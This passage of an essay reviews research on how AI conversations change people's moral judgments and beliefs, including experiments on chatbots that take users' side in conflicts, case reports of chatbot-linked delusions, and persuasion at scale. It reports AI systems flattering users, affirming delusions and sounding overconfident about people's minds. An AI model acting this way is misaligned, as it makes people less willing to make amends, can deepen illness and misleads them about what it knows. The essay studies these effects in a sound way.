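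Then they ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI took their side were about one point more convinced they were in the right than those whose AI disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The published confidence intervals imply effects of roughly 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and the drop in willingness to make amends was larger.

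Besides measuring stated willingness, Cheng and colleagues analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the disapproving response, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to behavior than stating an intention, but much easier than facing someone you have insulted.

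None of the experiments included a neutral response, partly because people tended to take neutral responses as approval. The gap between the groups may therefore come as much from criticism making people more willing to apologize as from flattery making them less willing. The gap matters either way for someone choosing how an AI should respond to a user who has behaved badly.

"You did nothing wrong" is a claim about oneself, and people seem to accept it without changing any deeper belief. The flattering responses mentioned the other person less often, which may have been enough to make people less willing to make amends. Like the mindfulness exercises that reduced guilt, the responses probably removed some of the discomfort that leads people to do so. An AI that used a comforting tone to talk someone out of believing in free will could have the same effect through the comfort alone, so an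 experiment on the belief itself would have to keep the tone the same in both groups.

### Chatbots and delusions

Agreement from an AI has had much worse results for some people. *Delusions by Design?* (Morrin et al., 2025) examined 17 reported cases in which people developed or deepened delusions while talking to chatbots. Some thought they had discovered the true nature of reality, and others thought the AI was conscious or divine. These are metaphysical beliefs, and the people who held them often believed they had a special role in the revelation.

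Case reports can't show that the chatbot was the cause. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because he can't sleep, just as he might once have written letters to a newspaper. But unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can reply within seconds and develop his theory, which could turn a passing idea into a fixed one, especially in someone already unwell.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't separate them from people whom ChatGPT made worse. To do that, researchers could compare otherwise similar people whose chatbots differed in how readily they agreed with users, for instance before and after a company changed its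 model.

The cases show that a few people can be badly harmed while the average user is unaffected. Smilansky had in mind the danger of a true but unwelcome doctrine, whereas the people in these cases welcomed a false one in which they were important.

### An AI compared with a page of text

An AI can tailor what it says, repeat it, earn a person's trust and reach many people. The evidence is uneven on whether each of these makes it more influential than the pages from Crick.

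Tailoring should help, because an AI can address the reason someone gives for believing in free will. A single tailored message was enough in *Just the Facts*, but none of the conditions used a standard message, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring added. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added less to political persuasion than training and instructions did. An AI's ability to produce relevant arguments on any topic may matter more than having information about the person.

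Repetition may be the most important difference, and it has been studied less. A text against free will seems to influence people mainly while something reminds them of it, and an AI that someone consults every day could keep reminding them. Churches also rely on weekly repetition, and people who stopped attending gave less even though they still believed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to the AI that flattered them, so people may also hear the most flattering claims most often. But nobody has followed people through months of such conversations.

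Trust seems to matter less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the advice changed their judgments just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Advice had a stronger effect, though, on people who saw its source as objective. Trust may matter more for claims that people can't check. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can weigh the AI's evidence, but someone told that an algorithm has found a weakness in their brain has little to go on except the algorithm's reputation.

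A tiny effect on each person can be important when an AI reaches many people. Suppose that 5 percent of people would cheat in some situation, that the tendency to cheat follows a bell curve, and that an AI shifts everyone by the 0.058 standard deviations calculated earlier for a text. The share who cheat would rise to about 5.6 percent. An ordinary experiment wouldn't detect that change, but among 100 million users, about 600,000 more people would cheat. Users' friends would also hear the same thing from the same AI, which is closer to the society-wide change that Smilansky and Caruso disagree about than anything psychologists have tested.

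### Self-knowledge and confident error

An AI can be wrong about people and still persuade them. The feedback about moral alarm was invented, yet most participants did not say they disbelieved it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" even though it had only repeated their own side of the story. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So a claim about oneself may feel like a discovery, but that feeling is poor evidence that the claim is true.

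Some claims an AI makes about a person are easy to check. If it tells a man that he is ruder to his wife than to his colleagues, he can reread his messages or ask her. If it tells him that he gives to charity to impress his sister, he can at least see whether he still gives when she won't find out. These claims are also the most likely to improve his behavior because, like the argument about eating meat, they concern something specific he can change. He can't test whether he has a lasting self in the same way, so an AI that sounds equally sure of all three claims is misleading him about how much it knows.

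A claim can also combine a truth with an error. "Your love for your daughter is only neurons firing" describes the brain reasonably well, but "only" implies that the love is worth less than it seemed. The argument about heat shows that this doesn't follow. A mother could accept what an AI said about her neurons, reject the conclusion about her love's worth, and have no reason to treat her daughter differently.
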